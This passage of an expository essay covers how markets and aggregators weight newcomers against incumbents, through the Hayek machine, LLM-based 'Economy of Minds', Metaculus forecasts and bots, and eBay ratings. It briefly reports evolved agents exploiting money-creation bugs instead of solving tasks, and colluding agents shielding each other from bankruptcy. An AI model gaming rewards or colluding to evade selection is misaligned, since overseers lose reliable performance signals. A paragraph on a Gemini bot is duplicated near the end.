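All these methods make newcomers wait for new results, which sometimes come too late. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines a salesman for a pyramid scheme who points out that every investor so far has received back 144% of the original stake after two years. That record will stay perfect until the scheme collapses.

A reader replied by picturing the mind as a market in which a simple trader has grown rich by betting that past returns will continue. Newer traders understand why the scheme must fail but have had no chance to earn anything. Under an ideal version of logical induction, they would gain influence only through their future trades, not through their arguments. As a shortcut for people with limited time, the reader proposed subsidising new traders according to how well they would have done had they traded earlier.

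The risk is overfitting, because someone can design a rule to match results that are already known. If a million rules guess 20 past yes-or-no outcomes at random, on average about one will match all 20. If each correct answer doubles a rule's money and each wrong answer wipes it out, the lucky rule's money grows about a million times. This is harmless if all the rules entered with a millionth of a dollar each, since the lucky one ends up with about $1 and the others with nothing. The harm comes when someone searches through the million rules in private and enters only the lucky one, with a normal stake.

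Some Bayesian methods guard against hypotheses that have known answers written into them by halving a hypothesis's starting weight for every extra bit in its program. Writing in 20 known answers takes about 20 bits, so the penalty cancels the gain. But nobody can reliably count the bits in a human argument or in a rule inside a large neural network, so it is safer to give a hypothesis less credit for matching past results than for predictions made in advance. In a market, credit for past results is also only approximate, because the newcomer's trades would have changed the prices at which everyone else traded.

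In an auction, most of the missing results are unknown. Oesterheld and colleagues define a test as any round in which the agent took the option that a hypothesis recommended, even if another hypothesis won. A newcomer could therefore receive credit for old rounds in which its advice matched what the agent did, but in those rounds it agreed with the incumbents. If a newcomer is valuable because it recommends something different, the agent still has to try its advice.

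## The Hayek machine and Economy of Minds

The auction in the previous section gives each decision to one hypothesis, and the reward arrives immediately. Many tasks take a long series of steps and give a reward only at the end, so the system must also determine which agents deserve credit. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) proposed the Hayek Machine, an artificial economy in which programs earn money by improving the whole system's performance. It is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices combine knowledge scattered among many people.

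Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested a later version of the Hayek machine on puzzles. Successful agents fund newcomers, which receive no allowance from the system.

### How credit travels back along a chain

Each agent is a program with its own wealth. In every auction,

1. each agent simulates its program on the current state of the world and estimates the value of the state it would reach,
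2. it bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less,
3. the highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction, and
4. the new winner carries out its actions, then collects any reward and the next winner's bid.

Suppose three agents bid 2, 5 and 9 in turn and together solve a problem with a reward of 10. The first pays 2 and receives 5, the second pays 5 and receives 9, and the third pays 9 and receives 10, so they gain 3, 4 and 1. The first agent's payment of 2 leaves the economy because there is no earlier winner to receive it. An agent profits if others will pay more for the world after it acts than it paid before acting.

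John Holland's classifier systems, which were earlier economies of this type, let several agents act at once and share the reward. An agent could therefore profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm.

### Children, tax and bankruptcy

An agent with more than ten times the starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It pays the child's starting capital from its own wealth and in return receives a tenth of the child's profits plus a small constant sum. Every agent also pays a tax on each instruction its program executes. If an agent's wealth falls below the starting capital, the system removes it and returns the remaining money to its parent.

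Baum and Durdanovic set the starting capital equal to the largest possible reward, for example 200. Every surviving agent can therefore afford any sensible bid, and an incumbent with 2,000 has no advantage over a newborn with 200 in a single auction. Extra wealth lets an agent fund children and absorb losses. The incumbent can lose 1,800 before the system removes it, while a newborn starts exactly at the limit, so one loss is enough to remove it. Newcomers therefore get a quick but very noisy trial. A failed trial costs the parent little, because if the child loses 5, the parent gets 195 back and can try again.

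Reproduction also limits hoarding. As long as an agent has more than 2,000, it puts 200 into a new child in each auction, so large savings keep funding trials of new agents. The tax limits hoarding much less. At Baum and Durdanovic's rate of one millionth per instruction, an agent that runs 1,000 instructions per problem pays 0.001 each time, so savings of 1,800 would last for 1.8 million problems.

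Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes an earlier version, in which the price mechanism is meant to let new agents enter if and only if they can expect to do better than their direct competitors. An equally good newcomer therefore fails the first section's entry test by design.

### What the economy learned

In Blocks World, a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks. It receives a reward only if it copies the whole stack and then declares that it has finished. Baum and Durdanovic started with random programs and presented larger problems as the economy improved. Their best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods solved stacks of at most 8 blocks.

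That run used a built-in function that counts the correctly placed blocks. Without that function, the economy solved stacks of about 50 blocks. The trained population had more than 1,000 agents of three types. A few removed wrong blocks, most added correct ones, and some declared the problem finished. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on the largest problems.

One version learned to solve 80% of Rubik's cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. Progress stopped after a few days because the next useful sequence of moves was too long for mutation to find, and bankruptcy can make room for better agents but not produce them.

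Baum and Durdanovic also let agents design new agents using their own rules. This performed 30% to 50% better than a control run that discarded the designed agents and used mutants instead, but the extra computing time cancelled the gain.

### What happens when money is easy to create

In the Hayek machine, all the money one agent pays goes to another agent, and new money enters only as a reward for solving problems. Baum and Durdanovic also ran economies that broke these rules. In some, new agents arrived with money from outside, and more than once a bug in the code created money. Each time, the agents learned to collect the new money and stopped cooperating to solve problems.

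Each winner pays the previous winner, so if newborns arrive with 200 each from outside and tend to bid too much, an agent can profit by selling them the world in any state, solved or not. The recurring allowance in the previous section is also new money, but there the winner's bid leaves the system, so no hypothesis can earn another's allowance. Funding newcomers through inflation is safer if they cannot pass the money to incumbents.

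These runs provide less evidence about inflation that raises the reward for each solved problem over time. Agents could still get the new money only by solving problems. But new agents' starting capital would have to rise at the same rate, or they would soon be unable to match the incumbents' bids.

### What happens when money leaks out

The economy also failed when taxes removed too much money. Baum and Durdanovic had to keep the tax below about one hundred-thousandth per instruction, or the economy collapsed to essentially random agents.

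Such a small tax can matter because the agents run so many instructions. As a rough example, if 1,000 agents each run 100 instructions in each of 100 auctions, they run ten million instructions per problem. If the reward is 100, a tax of one millionth per instruction takes 10 of it, and a tax ten times higher takes all of it. At that rate even good agents go broke, so the system keeps replacing them with untested ones.

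Decay that destroys money must therefore be slow compared with what good agents earn. A designer could instead keep the money in circulation by dividing the tax equally among all agents, as in the wealth tax on prediction markets. In the Hayek machine, however, bankruptcy renews the population only if idle agents lose money, and an equal share of the tax could keep some of them above the removal limit indefinitely.

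### Why random trials are expensive in long chains

In another control run, the system drew each auction's winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, so every bidder had some chance of a trial. The economy never solved Blocks World problems with more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube. The best agent rarely wins under this rule. If 1,000 agents bid 10 and the best bids 20, the best wins about one auction in 500.

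Making random trials rarer might reduce the damage they do, but even a low rate adds up over a long chain of auctions. If the system picks a random agent in 1% of auctions, a chain of 100 auctions has only a 37% chance of containing no random pick. Raising that chance to 90% requires cutting the rate to about 0.1%. Random picks do less damage where later agents can undo a bad move.

New agents can disrupt a working chain even when they win by bidding. In Blocks World, they often caused failures, so the average reward stayed below what the established agents could achieve. Baum and Durdanovic could recover the difference at any time by suspending agent creation.

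In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber report the same problem in their rebuild of a later version of the machine. They first installed five agents known to solve Blocks World together, and these reached stacks of 30 within 1,000 problems. When they let these agents have children, progress was much slower, even though the children were not mutated. Kwee and colleagues thought the likely cause was a rule that let newborns always win by bidding slightly more than the incumbents.

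Their version typically got stuck at stacks of 5 when it started without the five agents. They found the system hard to reproduce and said that making it stable was an art, so the results from 2000 may depend heavily on implementation details.

The second experiment shows how weight can lock in without any advantage in wealth. Agents had to find food in a small maze, using one bit of memory to tell apart two places that looked the same. The population grew to 1,000 or more and then shrank to eight. All eight bid 100, the full reward, although their wealth ranged from about 104 to 951.

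The solution included an unnecessary step, in which one agent changed the memory bit only because the next agent required it. A newcomer that could do without this step would have had to bid more than 100 for a state worth at most 100, so it could not profit from the saving, and the economy kept the slightly inferior solution.

### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Baum's economy with language models in *Economy of Minds*. In the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, Qi says the aim is to find out whether individually limited agents can form a system substantially more capable than any one of them.

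All agents in a population use the same unchanging language model and differ only in their prompts, the written instructions that tell each one when to wake up and what to do. At each step, the highest bidder among the awake agents acts and pays its bid to the previous winner. The last agent to act receives the reward for the task.

Agents also pay a fixed rent periodically, and the system removes those that run out of money. To replace them, a language model either makes small changes to the richest agent's prompt or rewrites a failed agent's prompt to correct its mistakes. The system also adds new agents at regular intervals, based on the richest or the poorest. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, restores the others' wealth and repeats the task, so a bad newcomer does not ruin the incumbents.

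The system sets each agent's bid once, when the agent first wakes up, and never changes it. The bid is slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees the newcomer one trial. Qi and colleagues found that this rule worked better than letting the language model choose bids, giving every agent the same bid, or setting bids in proportion to wealth. Past success therefore doesn't raise an agent's bid, but it does give the agent a longer life and more descendants.

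The published algorithm creates new money for newcomers' starting wealth instead of charging their parents for it. Baum and Durdanovic's control runs suggest this is dangerous, but the fixed bids limit the damage here because a newcomer can outbid the incumbent by only a small amount.

### Entry and decline with fixed bids

Suppose an incumbent bids 6 for control that is worth 10 in later payments and rewards, and each newcomer bids 0.1 more than the previous winner. An equally good newcomer takes over immediately and earns 3.9 each time it wins. Others can take over the same way until, after about 40 newcomers, the bid reaches 10. An equally good newcomer then has to pay 10.1 for control worth 10 and eventually goes bankrupt.

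Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid settles within one small increment of the best agent's value if payoffs stay stable and good newcomers keep arriving. Even a profitable newcomer can go bankrupt through early bad luck. The proof guarantees it only some chance of surviving, which rises with its starting wealth.

Bids can fall only when agents go bankrupt, which is a problem if conditions get worse. An incumbent that now bids too much can keep winning until its savings run out, as in the previous section's auction. Newcomers do not help, because each must bid even more.

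A fixed rent shortens this period only a little, and takes a smaller fraction of a rich agent's wealth than of a poor one's. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) suggest a rent proportional to wealth, charged only to the agent in control. At 1% per step, it would halve that agent's savings in 69 steps, however large they were. The rent is meant to stop an agent from holding on to control. In the Hayek machine, holding on costs nothing, because an incumbent that outbids its rivals pays itself. The rent also removes money from the economy, so it would have to stay small compared with rewards.

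Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose giving each agent an allowance when it enters. They leave it as an open problem to prove that a market with suitable starting wealth gives the best policy a fair chance.

Colluding agents can also protect one another from bankruptcy, because payments inside a group cancel out. Qi and colleagues show that bankruptcy is certain to eliminate such agents only if every group of them that could survive loses money to the outside. Otherwise a cartel may persist or even form a monopoly.

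### Results on five tasks

Most agents in the experiments could do only part of a task, because each had only one role, one tool or a tight limit on answer length. Qi and colleagues compared them with single agents that had full access to the task, and with several other systems. These included GEA, in which agents improve by sharing experience, OpenEvolve, which improves programs by repeated mutation and selection, and DOSA, a specialised method for chip design.

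| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | Single agent 51.9%, population before training 15.9% |
| Competition mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% | Single agent 44.3%, population before training 4.2% |
| Financial research | 60.0% | Single agent 45.0%, debating agents 50.0%, GEA 50.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | GEA 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best |
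| Chip design (energy × time, lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | OpenEvolve 930, best of repeated multi-agent runs without selection 999 |

The two engineering tasks give the clearest support. On data transfer, all methods used the same model, and the economy ran for 30 rounds compared with OpenEvolve's 300. The 57.0% on mathematics with Llama overstates the result, because it came from the best run. The mean was 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%. On the financial test, the lead over debating agents and GEA was only two questions out of 20.

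Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy on the financial task:

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copies of the richest agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions changed the mean score by less than one question. Removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered it the most, to well below the 45% the population scored before training. This suggests that renewing a population only from its richest members is a poor strategy, although part of the drop may come from having fewer new agents.

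On mathematics with Llama, multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean from 43.9% to 41.8%. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%. Large changes in the flow of money harmed this economy much less than they did Baum and Durdanovic's, though its best run fell from 57% to between 44% and 47% in each case.

### Whether early wealth lasted

Qi and colleagues tracked the wealth of individual agents on three of the chip-design problems. On one, two descendants of an established agent that summarised earlier attempts soon went bankrupt, so their descent did not protect them. On another, a family of planning agents produced two successful children and continued to dominate the auctions. On the third, a strong family of summarising agents coexisted with a struggling family of agents that carried out the plans.

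Broad abilities did not guarantee dominance either. In the financial task, the researchers added a generalist with access to all four tools. Its family grew briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks and then shrank back to one agent, while two families of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. The generalist collected broad advice, while each specialist learned to avoid the mistakes particular to its own tool.

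In scientific research, one family was much more dominant. Descendants of a single executor, an agent that carries out calculations, took part in nine of the eleven successful training tasks. Over five generations, the family's prompt gained checks such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. These checks helped in fields as different as cosmology and protein purification.

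The executor family also reduced the influence of other roles without outbidding them. An early successful run took ten steps, three of them by verifiers. A later one took three steps, none by verifiers, although some verifiers were still in the population. They did not wake up, apparently because the executor now did much of the checking itself.

This concentration seems partly deserved, since the family's prompts improved. But every successful chain that Qi and colleagues list includes an executor, so part of the family's dominance comes from filling that role. The system also bred from the richest agents, so a family with early luck would have had more chances to improve than an equally promising rival.

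A control without selection would help separate luck from merit. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one in its design for a market of 20 language-model agents. In the control, two random agents disappear each round, and mutated copies of randomly chosen agents replace them. By chance alone, about a quarter of pairs of agents would share a founder after 25 rounds. To test for lock-in directly, researchers could restart an economy several times with the same founders and see whether the same founder's descendants win each time.

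## Metaculus and the forecasting tournaments

Forecasters build a record on every question they answer, unlike agents in the previous section's auction economies, where only the winner produces a result. But whoever combines the forecasts still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform started by the scientists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. Users enter probabilities directly instead of trading contracts, so wealth gives them no extra weight, unlike in a prediction market. For years, Metaculus calculated two combined forecasts, one that weighted users by track record and one that ignored it. In November 2024 it retired the forecast that used track records and kept the other.

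### The Community Prediction

The forecast that Metaculus still uses is the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It includes only the latest forecast from each person. Number these from the oldest, n = 1, to the newest, n = N. Each then gets a weight proportional to

exp(√n).

Suppose five people have answered a question:

| Order of forecast | Forecast | exp(√n) | Share of the weight |
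|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 30% | 2.7 | 9% |
| 2 | 40% | 4.1 | 14% |
| 3 | 45% | 5.7 | 19% |
| 4 | 70% | 7.4 | 25% |
| 5 (newest) | 60% | 9.4 | 32% |

The weighted median is the forecast at which the shares of weight, added up from the lowest forecast, pass one half. The forecasts of 30%, 40% and 45% together hold 43% of the weight, and the forecast of 60% brings the total to 75%, so the Community Prediction is 60%. The unweighted median would be 45%.

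If the first person then enters 30% again, which Metaculus calls reaffirming, that forecast becomes the newest and gets 32% of the weight, while the others each drop one place. The Community Prediction falls to 45%, although nobody has changed their mind. People therefore gain influence by updating often, whether or not they are accurate.

In a crowd of 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has 5.4% of the weight, and the newest 13 together have more than half of it. Metaculus gives the rule of thumb that about √N people must forecast or update to change the Community Prediction substantially. Forecasts lose weight more slowly in larger crowds. With 100 forecasters, a forecast has half the weight of the newest one after about 13 more updates, and with 400 forecasters, after about 27.

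The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their dates, so a forecast could keep its weight for months on a question that gets few new ones. Metaculus therefore withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user renews it or has chosen a different limit. The default is 73 days for a question that stays open for two years.

Early forecasts can also sway later forecasters. To limit this, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after each question opens.

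### Old forecasts and old records

Recency weighting resembles the decay in earlier sections, but it discounts old forecasts because there has been news since they were made, whereas the decay discounts old track records because people's skill changes.

For example, a forecaster with ten years of excellent results may have last updated her election forecast in January. By June, a beginner who has read the latest polls may well have a better one. The veteran's skill hasn't declined, and her forecast regains its full weight as soon as she updates it. If the platform discounted her record instead of her old forecast, her forecasts would count for less on every question, including those she had answered that morning.

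The Community Prediction easily passes both of the first section's tests for lock-in. A newcomer has the same weight as an incumbent who forecasts at the same time, and an incumbent whose skill declines has no accumulated weight to keep. But the Community Prediction also gives a forecaster who has been right for years no more weight than one who has been wrong for years.

### The Metaculus Prediction

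The Metaculus Prediction, now retired, gave more weight to users with a higher reputation. New users started with a reputation of −0.5. Whenever a question resolved, the platform rescaled all forecasters' points on it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A user's reputation was roughly the average of their rescaled scores.

The starting penalty was only one twentieth of a standard deviation, so a good newcomer could overcome it quickly. A decline would have taken much longer to show if the average counted all results equally. Someone who averaged +5 over 400 questions and then 0 over the next 100 would still have had a reputation of +4.

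Reputation also depended on when people forecast. Those who answered shortly before a question closed earned few points, however accurate they were. A good late forecast could lower a user's reputation if the other forecasters' average points were positive.

The Metaculus Prediction also extremised the result, which means pushing it towards 0% or 100%. One way is to raise the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. Extremising makes sense if forecasters have different evidence for the same outcome, because the combined evidence is stronger than any one of them realises.

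Metaculus does not explain in its FAQ why it dropped the Metaculus Prediction, but it was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, their Brier scores were 0.107 and 0.108 respectively. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives a wider gap over all questions, 0.122 against 0.127, an improvement of 4%.

Even that 4% is not all due to track records. On 856 resolved questions, the recency-weighted median had a Brier score of 0.121. Keeping the same weights but taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of the median lowered the score to 0.116, a gain of about the same size that required no information about who had been right before. Metaculus' *The Million Prediction Hackathon Winners* reports that Peter Wildeford beat the Metaculus Prediction, in a contest to improve on it, with a method that averages the logarithms of the odds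 and extremises only some forecasts.

The benefit of extremising may also have faded. By Metaculus's own measure, the crowd was 22% underconfident before 2020, meaning that its probabilities were too close to 50%, and only 4% underconfident afterwards. A correction fitted to the older questions would have pushed the newer forecasts too far. A platform that relies on old results can therefore misjudge its whole crowd as well as individual members.

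### Points, scores and medals

For a long time, Metaculus ranked users by points. Every accurate forecast added to a user's total and no points expired, so the ranking favoured people who had joined early and answered many questions. Points accumulate the same way in the first section's example, where an equally good newcomer never catches up.

Metaculus later replaced points with two scores. One of them, the Baseline score, compares a forecast with chance, so answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores zero. The Baseline leaderboard still rewards volume, as Metaculus intended, because it adds up these scores. Someone who averages 10 points on 300 questions ranks above someone who averages 30 points on 50.

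The Peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question. Each comparison is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome to the other person's, and the score is the average of these comparisons. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20% throughout and the event happens, they score about +84, +41 and −124. The scores on each question add up to zero, so nobody gains by picking easy questions. The leaderboard shows each person's average, which removes most of the reward for forecasting on many questions.

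Both leaderboards cover fixed periods, and longer-running questions count towards longer periods. Each new period works like a reset, so newcomers and veterans start level. Veterans kept some recognition because Metaculus awarded medals retroactively for every period since the site began.

In the medal ranking, a gold medal is worth 10 points, a silver 4 and a bronze 1, and these values halve every year. A gold from four years ago therefore counts for less than a new bronze. Someone who wins gold every year approaches a total of 20 points. If that person then goes a year without a medal, their total falls to about 10, and a newcomer who wins gold that year draws level. Profiles also show the best rank a user has ever held.

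None of the scores in use today affects the Community Prediction:

| Measure | How the past counts | Effect on a combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Recency weight | A forecast loses weight as newer ones arrive | Sets the weights in the Community Prediction |
| Reputation | Average over past questions | Set the weights in the Metaculus Prediction until November 2024 |
| Metaculus points | Running total | Only through reputation |
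| Baseline score | Total for a period | None |
| Peer score | Average for a period | None |
| Medal rank | Medal values halve every year | None |

Scores decide who wins tournament prizes. When Metaculus recruits Pro Forecasters for special panels, it considers both their track records and how clearly they explain their reasoning.

### The crowd against its best members

If track records were very informative, a few people with excellent records should forecast better than a large mixed crowd. This can be tested on 1,033 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions with at least 50 forecasters each. The test is to rank the forecasters on each question by the reputation they had before it opened, then take the recency-weighted median forecast of the top 5, 10 and so on up to 30.

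The top five forecasters did worse than everyone else combined. The top ten did better than the rest only on questions with few forecasters. Top groups of 20 or more reliably beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but on questions with more forecasters, the rest always did better on average. The full crowd, including the top group, was almost always better than the top group alone.

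The top groups by reputation did much better than random groups of the same size, so reputation did identify skill. But the members of a small group have to be far more accurate to make up for its size. If errors are independent, the average of five people is as good as the average of 200 only if each of the five has one fortieth of the error variance. Forecasters share some errors, which averaging more people does not cancel, so the five need a smaller advantage than that.

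Some of the crowd's lead may also come from fresher forecasts. The scores cover the whole time a question is open, and in a crowd of 200 somebody is usually updating, while five experts can leave their forecasts unchanged for weeks. A panel that had to update every week might do better.

Removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate. Newcomers started with a reputation of −0.5, so this may have removed mostly new people rather than bad forecasters. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave weak forecasters less weight without excluding them, beat both the full crowd and the top groups in most of these comparisons.

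Across 90 data sets on other subjects, small groups selected for their good records did slightly better than the whole crowd.

The strongest experimental evidence for weighting is the 2017 comparison of polls and markets by Atanasov and colleagues, described in the first section, although it doesn't isolate the effect of track records. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll, and collected forecasts on 261 events over two seasons. The weighted polls' lead over the market was largest early in long questions.

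On Metaculus, weighting forecasters by track record improved the Brier score by 1% to 4%, even with extremising included. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the crowd without such weights has an average Peer score of 14.8 and has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016.

### How many questions identify skill

A track record is most useful when it is long, but questions take time to resolve. This was a serious problem in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, launched in 2017. IARPA randomly assigned volunteers to three research groups, so no group could recruit better people than the others. Each season lasted only six to eight months, and the groups had to find their best forecasters in that time.

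One of the groups, SAGE, gave 1,939 volunteers a set of tests that took 51 minutes on average. Only 559 of them went on to forecast, and 326 made at least five forecasts. Between March and November 2018, those 326 could choose from 188 questions, which stayed open for 68 days on average. They answered 14 questions each on average.

Fourteen results are weak evidence of skill. In MacKay's example from the first section, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 40% of the time over 14.

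For real forecasters, we can roughly estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from skill, using the correlation of 0.70 between consecutive seasons that Karvetski and colleagues found. If skill is stable and the rest is chance, skill accounts for 70% of the variation in one season's scores and chance for 30%. With a quarter as many questions, the variation from chance is four times as large, so skill accounts for only 0.7/(0.7 + 1.2), or 37%. With a tenth as many, it accounts for 19%. These figures are probably too high, because the measure behind the 0.70 also rewarded people for answering more questions.

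The same figures can help us decide how much weight to give a short record. A forecaster who finishes a full season 10 points above average is likely to be about 7 points above average in the long run. If the forecaster has the same lead after only a quarter of a season, the best estimate of their long-run lead is 3.7 points. Shrinking short records towards the average in this way lets newcomers gain weight gradually and keeps one lucky month from putting them at the top.

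Comparisons are harder when people choose their own questions and answer them at different times. Forecasting gets easier as the resolution date approaches, so raw accuracy flatters people who answer late, whereas Metaculus's old points penalised them. SAGE's researchers adjusted for timing and used item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes account of which questions a person answered. Its best-known version is

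chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Take a question with b = 0 and two people with skills of 1 and 0. If a is 2, their chances are 88% and 50%, so the result tells us a good deal about who is better. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 50%, and the result tells us much less. Records adjusted in these ways predicted later accuracy better than simple averages did.

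Before any questions have resolved, an organiser can look for other signs of skill. The SAGE tests covered intelligence, thinking style and knowledge of politics. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. The tests were most useful while records were short, and past performance became the better predictor as results accumulated. Cooke's method asks people questions whose answers the organiser already knows and checks whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

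Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tested ways to weight people without using their track records, such as favouring those who give better reasons or are more willing to change their minds. On three data sets, most of their methods did better than a plain average or median. Such methods could give a newcomer a fair starting weight, though people may learn to fake these qualities once they bring influence.

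Identifying people early also changes how they are treated afterward. The Good Judgment Project, which took part in IARPA's earlier tournament, named its most accurate members "superforecasters" and worked to develop their skills. They stayed accurate, perhaps partly because of the title and the support. An equally promising forecaster who narrowly missed selection got neither, so an early lead could become a real difference in skill.

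### Records of forecasting bots

Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI bots, programs that typically search the news and prompt language models for a probability. In these tournaments, now called FutureEval, a team of the best bots competes with a team of ten Pro Forecasters. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome.

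*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots nearly tied with the Pros. The bots averaged −0.26 points per question against them, giving the true outcome about 0.3% less probability than the Pros did, and the difference was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, or about 11% less probability.

Choosing members by record helped a lot among bots, whereas the human crowd on Metaculus did better with everyone included. One likely reason is the quality of the field, since Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots to compare language models, including old and weak ones. Many bots also use the same few models and news sources, so they probably share errors that averaging can't remove. In the spring 2026 season, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse.

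In the spring season, Metaculus ranked the bots by their total scores on 198 questions that the Pros did not see, then compared the top ten with the Pros on 99 others. Using separate questions prevented a bot from qualifying through luck on the questions used for the comparison. But both sets came from the same season, so the comparison shows the value of a current record. A system choosing its bots in January would have had only the previous season's results, and the comparison does not show how useful those would have been.

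Even 198 questions gave an unstable ranking. If Metaculus had ranked the bots on all 297 questions, cassi and jonahSingerbot would have replaced laertes and nostreambot on the ten-member team. On the 99 shared questions, cassi and jonahSingerbot were the fourth and sixth best bots, while laertes and nostreambot were outside the top 20. But a few months later, laertes was leading the 2026 Summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, according to a leaderboard from 20 August in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

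In the spring season, two bots that answered only 51 and 137 questions had average scores high enough for the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st because Metaculus ranks bots by their total scores. Ranking by totals protects the ranking from short lucky runs, but it also holds back a good bot that enters late.

A bot's track record may not reflect its current abilities, because its maker can replace the language model behind it and keep the name. In the spring season, Metaculus let outside makers change models and prompts whenever they liked, but kept its own bots fixed. A weight based on a bot's whole record would credit or penalize a new model for its predecessor's results.

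Waiting for a long record under each new model is hardly practical. The average scores of the spring season's top ten bots ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and their 95% confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide on average, so 297 questions were too few to separate them clearly. Halving the width of those intervals would take about 1,200 questions, or four seasons of the same size. In less time than that, between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bot team's score against the Pros rose from −20.03 to −1.25, so ratings based on old results would have been far too low for the newer bots.

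Resetting a bot's track record with each new model would discard useful evidence too, since its success also depends on the software around the model. Metaculus's best simple bot, which gives a language model one fixed prompt, came second in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the best of these simple bots had fallen to 18th, although it used a newer model. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which asked 39 developers about the autumn 2025 season, concluded that the surrounding software makes a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models. A maker's earlier results should therefore still count after a change of model, but for less than before.

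A newer model does not always score higher. The in-house bots all used much the same prompt, and the one running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort averaged 11.3 points, while the one running its successor, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.6 at the same setting. That gap may be due to chance. A bot's ranking can also change when its model stays the same. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a bot running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as 37th among the 51 most active entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup and 23rd among 42 that autumn.

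a bot running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37th place among the 51 most active entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, and in 23rd place among 42 that autumn.

The quickest way to judge a change is to run the old and new versions on the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Metaculus did this with eight pairs of in-house bots that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 250 times if the pairs were independent. Running two versions of a program side by side is inexpensive, and the new one can build the track record that determines its weight before it replaces the old one.

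By default, Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction, however good their track records. Including them under the current rule, which gives newer forecasts more weight, would be risky because a bot can re-enter its forecast every hour and so always be among the newest. Thirteen such bots in a crowd of 100 would permanently hold more than half of the weight.

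## Seller ratings on eBay and what forgetting does to effort

eBay sellers can adapt to the scoring rule, like a bot that keeps re-entering its forecast. This can change the quality of what they deliver, because they decide how honestly to describe an item and how carefully to pack it. A seller's weight here is its share of buyers' purchases. Earlier sections gave statistical reasons to forget old results, but on eBay the length of the record also affects how hard sellers try.

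### From a lifetime percentage to twelve months

eBay sums up a seller's record in two numbers. The feedback score adds a point for each positive rating and subtracts one for each negative, according to Auction Nudge's *An Absolute Beginner’s Guide to the eBay Feedback System*. The other number is the percentage of ratings that are positive. Until May 2008 it covered a seller's whole history, and since then it has covered only the past 12 months. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) gives the reasons: recent ratings better represent a seller's performance, and a year is long enough to show trends and to keep one bad transaction from having too large an effect.

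The feedback score still counts everything since registration, so an equally good seller who joined later never catches up. In the same month, eBay started crediting repeat purchases by the same buyer, up to one point a week, and applied the change back to 1996, which favored established sellers even more. One seller commenting on ChannelX (2008), a news site for online traders, reported gaining nearly 2,000 points while their feedback percentage fell from 99.9% to 99.7%.

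The May 2008 formula divided positive ratings by all ratings, including neutral ones. eBay dropped the neutral ratings that August, according to Toolhaus, a site with tools for reading eBay feedback. A seller with 97 positive ratings, two neutral and one negative would have gone from 97% to 99%. The current percentage covers 12 months and leaves out neutral ratings and repeat purchases by the same buyer in the same week, according to Web Retailer's *eBay Feedback*.

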